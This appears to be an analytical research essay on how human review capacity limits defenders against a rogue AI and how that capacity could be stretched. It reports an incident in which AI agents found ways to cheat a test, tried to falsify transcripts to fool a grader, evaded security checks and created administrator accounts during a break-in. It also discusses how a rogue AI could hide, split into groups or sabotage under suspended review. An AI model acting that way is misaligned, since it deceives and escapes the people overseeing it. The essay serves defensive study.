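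However, the agents wasted a lot of labor. Within hours of starting to communicate, they had worked out how to produce the secret answer to any task. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, puts the time at four hours in a summary with the same title. But the agents wrongly concluded from a research paper about the test that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify any that had cheated. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

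Instead, they spent days on projects to fool the imaginary grader. METR estimates that these projects accounted for most of the activity on the agents' message board from the evening of July 9 until the attack began, and the attack grew out of them. By the end of July 13, the agents still had no general way to fool the grader. A person who knew how the scoring worked could have corrected the mistake in one sentence, so working without people put the agents at a disadvantage here.

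Coordination also took up labor. Of the roughly 70,000 messages, excluding files, that METR could sort by type, about 27% were questions or requests and fewer than 10% reported results. The most active early coordinator, which assigned work to hundreds of other agents, wrote in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts". Agents overwrote one another's work, set off their own alarms and apologized for the confusion. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, the group began to sign important messages cryptographically, but at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

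The agents created their own approvals. They assigned owners to shared resources, announced risky plans in advance, and let others veto them. One agent found that a file belonging to an unresponsive teammate had disappeared. It had a backup, but it announced a countdown first and replaced the file only when nobody objected. Another agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections, which was too short for anyone to answer. A third asked the group whether it could email a researcher for access to data, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering.

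A rogue AI may also find it useful to have some actions checked before they take effect, but it can use copies of itself as reviewers. If one copy in ten only checked the others, the rogue AI would lose 10% of its labor at any size, and its review capacity would grow with every chip it added. Defenders who rely on human reviewers can't expand their review capacity by adding chips. The rogue AI's checks may be poor, though, since copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. All 1,200 agents could read the same paper, and the group kept acting on the same wrong conclusion.

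Several agents volunteered for tests that risked ending their own runs, and at least one appears to have crashed permanently. During one five-minute interval, seven agents stopped running, more than in any other such interval over 16 hours. Then, early on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including every main attack coordinator that METR identified. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs. An AI that runs on other people's computers can lose its workforce this way at any time.

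Heavy activity also attracts attention. In an earlier episode, agents sent so much traffic through the same download service that it failed on July 4. The failure triggered an investigation, and OpenAI shut down the service and cancelled the agents' access the next day. The replacement service started empty, so the agents lost the messages they had stored in the old one.

Of the demands on a rogue AI's labor, hiding is the one for which the incident provides the least evidence. The agents often worked around automated security checks but rarely considered how to keep people from noticing them. They did try to deceive the imaginary grader, and more than 15% of the early coordinator's assignments concerned ways to falsify transcripts. A rogue AI that wanted to evade human investigators for months would probably have to spend at least that share of its labor on hiding.

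These findings don't give a measured percentage. METR had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and the agents made errors. It could not determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. It also found that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent would probably not have reached alone, so some of the labor spent on communication was worthwhile.

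People who direct AI attacks keep a little control over them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organizations. The AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results, much as defenders do.

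Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*, a second-hand account, reports that in May 2026 the security company Sysdig recorded an intrusion in which an AI agent got from a vulnerable server to a stolen database in under an hour. Even if a person chose the target, an hour leaves little time for approvals along the way. Criminals can also skip most of the review that defenders do, because they don't mind breaking a victim's servers by mistake.

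### What slowed the defenders in July

The defenders in the Hugging Face incident lost more time to misjudgment than to review queues. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents taking the same test, and responders traced it to the agents' misuse of the download service. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After the July 4 failure, the incident response leaders did not recognize how significant the agents' messages were, and testing resumed on July 7. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on July 20, a week after the break-in had ended.

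More reviewers might not have changed this, because a person reviewed the June alert and made the wrong call. Once OpenAI understood the problem, it acted fast. In the first hours of July 20, its responders disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. OpenAI needed no one else's permission because these were its own systems.

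Hugging Face's response to the incident is a good example of ungated work, where defenders can turn computing power directly into useful results. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI analyzed a log of more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, while the usual methods would have taken days. A person spending one minute on each event would have needed 283 hours.

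Hugging Face did run into a different restriction. It first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. It then ran a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. The attacking agents did not have this problem because OpenAI had switched off the corresponding filters for its tests. Restrictions like this can reduce the defenders' usable labor even on ungated work, and the formula for the effective lead does not include them.

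### The lead after the rogue AI's own costs

Suppose a rogue AI loses half its labor to hiding, obtaining computers, making mistakes and coordinating. The evidence doesn't establish that figure, which only illustrates the effect of a large loss. In the example, the rogue AI would have 5,000 of its 10,000 workers left for the contest itself, and every effective lead the defenders hold would double.

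Defenders also make mistakes and have to coordinate. If they lose half their labor to this too, they have 500,000 productive workers instead of a million. The last column of the table includes this loss, on the assumption that it takes no extra reviewer time.

| Gated share | No losses | Rogue AI loses half | Both sides lose half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 to 1 | 200 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 10% | 64 to 1 | 128 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
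| 50% | 12.8 to 1 | 25.6 to 1 | 25.6 to 1 |
| 100% | 6.4 to 1 | 12.8 to 1 | 12.8 to 1 |

When the gated share is 50% or more, the defenders' own wasted labor makes no difference. They can use at most 128,000 productive workers and have chips to spare, so they can make up for the waste by running more workers. The rogue AI can't do this because it already uses every worker it has. This is one case in which the defenders' surplus computing power still helps them after the review limit binds.

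Even so, a single doubling of its computing power would make up for the rogue AI losing half its labor. If its computing power grew 4.6-fold a year, that would take five and a half months. To bring the defenders' lead back to 100 to 1, overhead would have to take up 87% of the rogue AI's labor at a gated share of 50%, and 94% at a gated share of 100%.

The rogue AI's losses also depend on how it organizes itself. It could split into groups that don't communicate, so that finding one group wouldn't lead defenders to the rest. But each group would need its own workers to obtain computers and keep them secret. If that took 30 workers per group, groups of 60 would use half their labor on it, while groups of 600 would use 5%. The larger groups would be more productive but easier to find, and defenders who shut one down would remove ten times as many workers.

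The effort of staying hidden may therefore matter most because it keeps the rogue AI small. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but could not make them very robust if people were actively trying to shut them down. Models have improved since then. If defenders could hold the rogue AI to 1,000 workers instead of 10,000, their lead at a gated share of 50% would be 128 to 1 without adding reviewers.

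Shutting down the copies may also take fewer approvals than the formula implies, because the formula assumes that the need for gated work grows with the size of the defenders' workforce. The 10,000 reviewers in the example can make 32,000 decisions an hour. If the defenders knew where all 10,000 copies were running, and each approval removed one copy, the reviewers could approve every removal in under 20 minutes. Finding the copies would be the hard part, but much of that work is ungated, so the idle AI workers could do it.

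But only people with authority over those machines could give the approvals. If only 100 of the 10,000 reviewers had that authority, they could make 320 decisions an hour, and removing every copy would take 31 hours. A rogue AI that started more than 320 new copies an hour would add copies faster than defenders could remove them.

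## Ways to get more AI work from the same reviewers

Defenders who run short of reviewers can let more actions proceed without approval, cover many actions with one approval, make each review quicker, or add approvers. Reducing the number of decisions usually helps more than speeding them up, because a person needs some minimum time to judge anything properly, while one approval can cover thousands of actions.

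### Sorting actions by risk

Defenders can start with low-risk, reversible actions, which Reid and colleagues suggest letting automated rules handle. People would still review actions that are irreversible, high-impact or unfamiliar, or that affect outsiders. At a power company, for example, an AI worker could restart a test server by itself but would need an engineer's approval to change a substation's settings.

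Requiring approval only for risky actions saves less review time than the number of dropped approvals suggests, because risky actions tend to take longest to judge. The reviewer in the earlier example had a span of 6.4 AI workers and spent an average of 15 minutes on each action. That average might come from a quarter of the actions taking 30 minutes and the rest taking ten. If the company stops requiring approval for the ten-minute actions and inspects 5% of them afterwards, each worker needs 3.9 minutes of review per hour, down from 7.5. Dropping 75% of the approvals therefore raises the span to 12.2, slightly less than double.

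The gain is larger when risky actions are rare. In Anthropic's sample of its customers' agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. If the reviewer checked only that share of actions in advance, at 30 minutes each, and inspected 5% of the rest at 10 minutes each, the span would be about 130, and the inspections would take two thirds of the reviewer's time.

Inspecting a sample finds common mistakes but usually misses rare ones. Suppose AI workers take 10,000 unapproved actions a day and reviewers inspect 500 of them. At ten minutes per action, this takes 13 full-time reviewers, compared with 260 for inspecting everything. If 1% of the actions are faulty, the reviewers will come across about five faulty ones a day. But if an AI worker plants a single back door, there is a 95% chance that nobody inspects that action.

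An untrustworthy AI worker could also get around the sorting. If it labels its own actions, it can label a dangerous one routine, or split it into steps that each look harmless. Reid and colleagues describe another route, the "confused deputy", in which an agent without permission for an action gets an agent with permission to do it. Language models are especially prone to this because developers generally don't train them to question a user's authority. Software can reduce the danger by checking permission again at every sensitive action and giving each agent only the permissions its task requires.

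Reid and colleagues also recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer at each level of risk. When requests exceed that maximum, the organization has to slow its agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

The organization would have to find the right maximum by planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewer catches. This is slow, because a reviewer who gets one planted error a day sees only 30 in six working weeks. If the reviewer catches 27 of them, the true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 74% to 98%.

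Planted errors might also help reviewers catch more real ones, as bursts of targets did in Wolfe's experiments. But they take up review time and could lead to more false alarms.

### Approving a rule or a plan once

An American judge can authorize the government to enter many people's computers with a single warrant. Until December 2016, judges could generally issue search warrants only for property in their own district, and there are 94 federal districts. A change to the rules of criminal procedure then let a magistrate judge issue one warrant for hacked computers in five or more districts.

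The Justice Department used such warrants against PlugX, a spying program. It said hackers backed by the Chinese government had installed PlugX on computers around the world. The program could delete itself on command, so the FBI sent that command to the infected machines. Nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025 covered about 4,258 American computers, or roughly 470 per warrant. If a judge spent four hours on each warrant (an invented figure), that would be about 30 seconds per computer.

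Approving the whole group worked because the FBI did the same thing on every machine and had tested the command beforehand. A rogue AI would have no reason to include a command that deletes it, and it could alter its software from one machine to the next. AI workers might have to improvise to remove it, and a judge would struggle to approve improvised steps in advance. The warrants also expire within 14 days and give no authority over computers in other countries.

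Militaries approve rules in much the same way. Under the standing American rules of engagement, a unit may defend itself against a hostile act or clear hostile intent without asking anyone. Senior officials can also declare an enemy force hostile. Units may then attack its members once they have identified them, so one declaration can replace thousands of separate requests.

A bad rule can cause the same mistake repeatedly. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq as a missile that homes in on radar and shot it down, killing both crew members. A British inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world rather than the kinds Iraq was likely to have.

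An AI worker could also submit its plan for approval before starting. Reid and colleagues raise this idea for agents whose possible actions are too varied to assess in advance. The repair described earlier, with 20 approvals that take 30 minutes each, would then wait half an hour instead of ten hours. People may also read plans more carefully than individual commands, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often.

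Once a person has approved a plan, software has to make sure the AI worker follows it. The defender may also need to withdraw permission during a long task, for example after learning that a server controls medical equipment. Reid and colleagues warn that checking permissions only at the start would miss the change, so a withdrawal has to interrupt agents that are already working.

### Letting AI check the work first

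Some of the best evidence that AI can reduce human review comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned women to this procedure or to one in which an AI system rated each mammogram's risk and marked suspicious areas. In the AI group, two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest risk rating, and one read the rest.

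In the first results, which Kristina Lång and colleagues published in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2023, the AI-assisted group needed 46,345 readings, 44% fewer than the other group's 83,231. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.1 when they didn't, and the rate of false alarms was the same. If AI reduced a reviewer's work by the same percentage, the span in the example would rise from 6.4 to 11.5.

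Defenders shouldn't count on such a good result. Radiologists can learn from biopsies and later screenings whether the AI was right, and tumors don't change their appearance to fool it. The AI in this trial was also accurate, whereas the simulated AI in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment gave wrong ratings that misled even very experienced radiologists.

AI can also help reviewers by searching, grouping and summarizing the records of what agents did. This is useful when 50 agents have worked on a repair and no single log covers all of it. But a reviewer who reads only the summary depends on it completely, and won't find a back door it leaves out, however carefully they read.

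AI checkers can be far more consistent than tired people. The automated check in Anthropic's test missed 11% of the planted commands, far fewer than the testers did. Two such checks that failed independently would together miss 1.2%, but two copies of the same model might miss almost all the same commands, leaving the combined rate near 11%. An AI worker's own mistakes could be even harder to catch than planted commands, because a checker built on the same model may mark them correct.

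This is the objection in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In its model, the cost of verifying a task is whichever is lower, the human cost or the AI cost, and the AI cost falls as computing power grows. More and more tasks therefore count as verified. But if the checker and the worker fail in the same ways, the AI workers' true alignment can get worse while the measured share of verified work holds steady. The paper's formula for where alignment settles is:

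alignment = *T* / (*T* + *η* × gap)

In the formula, *T* is the human time spent on oversight, *η* is how strongly AI tends to drift from what people want, and the gap is the difference between what AI can do and what people can verify. With invented values of 1 for *T* and *η* and 0.25 for the gap, alignment settles at 0.80. If AI checkers reduce the measured gap to 0.1, alignment appears to rise to 0.91. But if shared errors also raise *η* to 5, alignment actually falls to 0.67. The paper doesn't estimate how strong the shared errors are, so this example shows only that such a fall is possible.

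A defender can reduce shared errors by using a checker from a different developer. Keeping the checker's scores out of the AI worker's training also helps because, as Reid and colleagues point out, training on those scores rewards whatever exploits the checker's weaknesses.

Agents that would check when working alone can fail to check when working in a group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one Claude agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

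The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught. With the three models that showed the largest gaps, teams scored 35, 36 and 59 points lower than a single agent. With two less capable models, the difference was five points or less.

Agents in teams mostly stuck to their own part of the program. They were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data, and less likely to fix a dangerous result when they found one. Across all five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. The difference fell to four points when Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

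Adding AI review did not reliably help, whether it was done by separate reviewers, by programmers reviewing one another, or by the team's manager. Telling reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system did not reliably help either. It worked better to make one agent, the safety lead, responsible for the whole program, with the power to change any file. Having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work also helped.

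| Change to the team | Gain in safety score |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 points (may be chance) |
| Written safety requirements | 15 points |
| Safety lead | 26 points |
| Safety lead and written requirements | 32 points |

These experiments used only Claude models. On a second task, recommending news articles, the most capable model's team scored just three points below a single agent. The agents were also cooperating, whereas defenders may suspect theirs of sabotage. An untrustworthy safety lead would be especially dangerous because it could change every file.

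### Fewer decisions or faster ones

The span formula shows how much more defenders could gain from approving rules than from speeding up each review. In the earlier example, a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each repair and has a span of 6.4. Suppose AI assistance cuts the time to ten minutes, or at best to five, the minimum the reviewer needs to understand the repair and take responsibility for it. Or suppose the reviewer instead spends ten hours approving a rule for a whole type of repair, since a rule deserves much more care. All of these times are invented.

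| Remedy | Span |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4 |
| AI assistance cuts review to ten minutes | 9.6 |
| AI assistance cuts review to five minutes | 19.2 |
| Each rule covers 50 repairs | 8 |
| Each rule covers 500 repairs | 80 |
| Each rule covers 500 repairs, but 10% of all repairs fall outside the rules | 37 |

A rule that covers only 50 repairs is hardly worth the trouble, because it still takes 12 minutes of review per repair. At 500 repairs, the time drops to 1.2 minutes, and repairs that don't fit any rule then take up most of the review time. If one repair in ten is such an exception, the span can't exceed 64 even if approving the rules takes no time.

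Reducing the number of decisions therefore matters most, provided the work is repetitive enough for rules to cover it. With a span of 37, the defenders in the earlier example who led by 12.8 to 1 would lead by 74 to 1. An opposing AI that keeps changing its methods would produce more exceptions, which would make AI assistance relatively more valuable.

### Replacing reading with machine-checked proof

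For some software, reviewers can rely on a machine-checked proof instead of reading the code. Someone first states a property in a formal language, for instance that a program never writes outside its own memory. An AI model then writes a proof that the code has this property, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step. If the model makes something up, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, prefers such a proof to human review of AI-written code.

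Proving that software has specific security properties used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem showed that AI could produce such proofs for many programs at once. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

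The project built on fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any crash it. A proof can cover all inputs, including those a test never tries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs for inputs under 64 megabytes. They show that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

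*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs too long for anyone to read. At one line per second, a person would need 50,000 hours to read all 180 million lines. People also didn't have to write a new specification for each library, because the project automatically converted the existing tests into specifications, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A single human judgment, that these programs should never crash, was therefore enough for all 239 libraries.

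That judgment covers only part of what a reviewer needs to know. A password library that accepted every password would pass as long as it never crashed. The proofs assume a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, while most servers use other types of processor. The work also created more to review. Claude found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed and prepared fixes, according to OpenNET, and someone has to approve each fix before it goes into a library.

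A valid proof can also establish almost nothing if the specification is too weak. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer isn't negative, a program that always returns zero will pass.

In a reproduction of an existing method, a Claude model wrote simple programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. On one set of tasks, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% contained no formal statement of what the result should be, and only 1.9% referred to a property in a separate specification. The original method didn't ask for such statements, so these figures don't measure how well AI can write them. But a company that counted accepted programs would have greatly overestimated how much assurance it had.

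Vempaty and colleagues also built a stricter system that required every proof to refer to the specification, but 11.5% of the verified programs on one set of tasks and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. The most likely reason is a faulty specification. The same kind of mismatch has occurred in mathematics, where about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026).

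Reviewers therefore still have to read the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. They work for a verification company, which has an interest in that conclusion, but the failures above support it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but doesn't feel confident in a system just because it has been verified, partly because people use "verified" to mean very different things.

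The method saves the most review time when one specification covers many repairs. For example, defenders might require every patched program to behave exactly as before on all inputs that don't trigger the flaw. Requiring a proof of this should catch patches like those in the 1Password experiment that apparently closed the flaw but changed what the program did. Writing and checking a specification for a single three-line repair with its own requirements could easily take longer than reading the repair.

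### Training more reviewers

Training adds reviewers slowly and at first makes the shortage worse. Suppose a defender with 10,000 reviewers trains 2,000 more, and each trainee takes up a fifth of an experienced reviewer's time for a year. Review capacity falls by 4% during that year, then rises to 20% above where it started. By comparison, the capacity to run AI agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year.

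AI may also take over the work from which people learn to be reviewers. Junior engineers learn to judge code by writing and repairing it, and companies can now give much of that work to AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls this the "Missing Junior Loop". In the model, people's expertise eventually settles at:

long-run expertise = (time on routine work + time on simulated practice) / rate of fading

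If people spend all their working time on routine tasks and their expertise fades by 10% a year, it settles at 10 units. If AI then takes over 80% of those tasks, their expertise falls towards 2 units, reaching 6.9 after five years and 4.9 after ten. At the same wage, verifying a given piece of work would eventually cost five times as much.

Practice on simulated attacks could make up for some of this. If people spent 30% of their time on it, expertise would settle at 5 units, and verification would take only twice as much effort as before. The paper argues that such practice can teach people only what is already known, since AI could also learn any task that a computer can simulate perfectly. A reviewer who has trained only on known attacks may therefore be poorly prepared for a rogue AI that invents new ones.

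Reviewers' decisions can also become training data for the AI that later replaces them, which the paper calls the "Codifier's Curse". Defenders might welcome this where AI can safely take over the checking, but it gives young people less reason to spend years becoming experts. According to the paper, AI tutors and simulations should also shorten the time it takes to master a field, so the supply of reviewers won't necessarily shrink. The paper has no measurements showing which effect is larger.

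Reid and colleagues recommend reserving some decisions for people to make themselves, so that they keep their skills. This takes review time now to protect review capacity later. It might also help reviewers notice odd proposals from AI workers, because they would still know how they would have done the job.

Defenders can add reviewers faster by giving authority to people who are already competent to review. American electric utilities have a program for lending one another cybersecurity staff in an emergency. Visiting engineers could approve repairs if the utilities had agreed beforehand which ones and who pays for mistakes. They would be most useful for standard equipment, since they wouldn't know the peculiarities of the local network. Small utilities could also use visiting engineers to share one review queue, which would shorten their waits.

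### Suspending approval in an emergency

A defender under attack could stop requiring human approval of AI work until the attack is over. American surveillance law allows a limited version of this. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorize surveillance of a suspected foreign agent without a court order, but must inform a judge at the time and apply for the order within seven days. If the court refuses, the surveillance has to stop and the government generally can't use what it learned.

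Suspending approval removes the delay immediately but leaves the review work for later. The earlier example had a million AI workers and 10,000 reviewers on duty. If all the workers took one gated action every two hours, six hours without approval would produce three million actions. Checking them all afterwards would keep the reviewers busy around the clock for nearly four days, even with no new requests. Checking a 5% sample would take less than five hours.

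The damage may be done before a reviewer finds the problem. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. That was an ordinary software mistake that became obvious within minutes, but an AI worker trying to do harm could choose actions that nobody would notice for weeks.

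If the defenders' own AI is untrustworthy, suspending approval gives it a chance to do the harm that review was supposed to prevent. If one action in 10,000 is sabotage, six hours without approval would include 300 such actions, and a 5% sample would contain about 15 of them. Finding even one would alert the defenders, but by then the AI could have given itself permanent access or deleted the logs. The AI would also have a reason to cause an emergency or falsely report one.

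Defenders can limit this risk by deciding in advance which approvals to keep. During an attack, an AI worker could isolate infected machines without approval but still need a person's permission to create administrator accounts, change the logs, start more AI workers or do anything irreversible. If those actions are rare, requiring approval for them slows the response only slightly.

The suspension also has to end properly, because an AI worker might start other agents during the emergency, and they could keep running with emergency permissions afterward. Reid and colleagues suggest controls that would help, including a time limit on every agent, a cap on how many can run, and a shutdown command that stops an agent and any others it has started.

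Someone still has to decide that there is an emergency, and most defenders would learn of an attack from the same AI systems that would operate with less review once an emergency is declared. Before declaring one, a person could check the report against records that those systems can't alter, or against a monitoring tool built by a different developer. This check takes one reviewer a few minutes, much less time than the thousands of approvals that the declaration would suspend.
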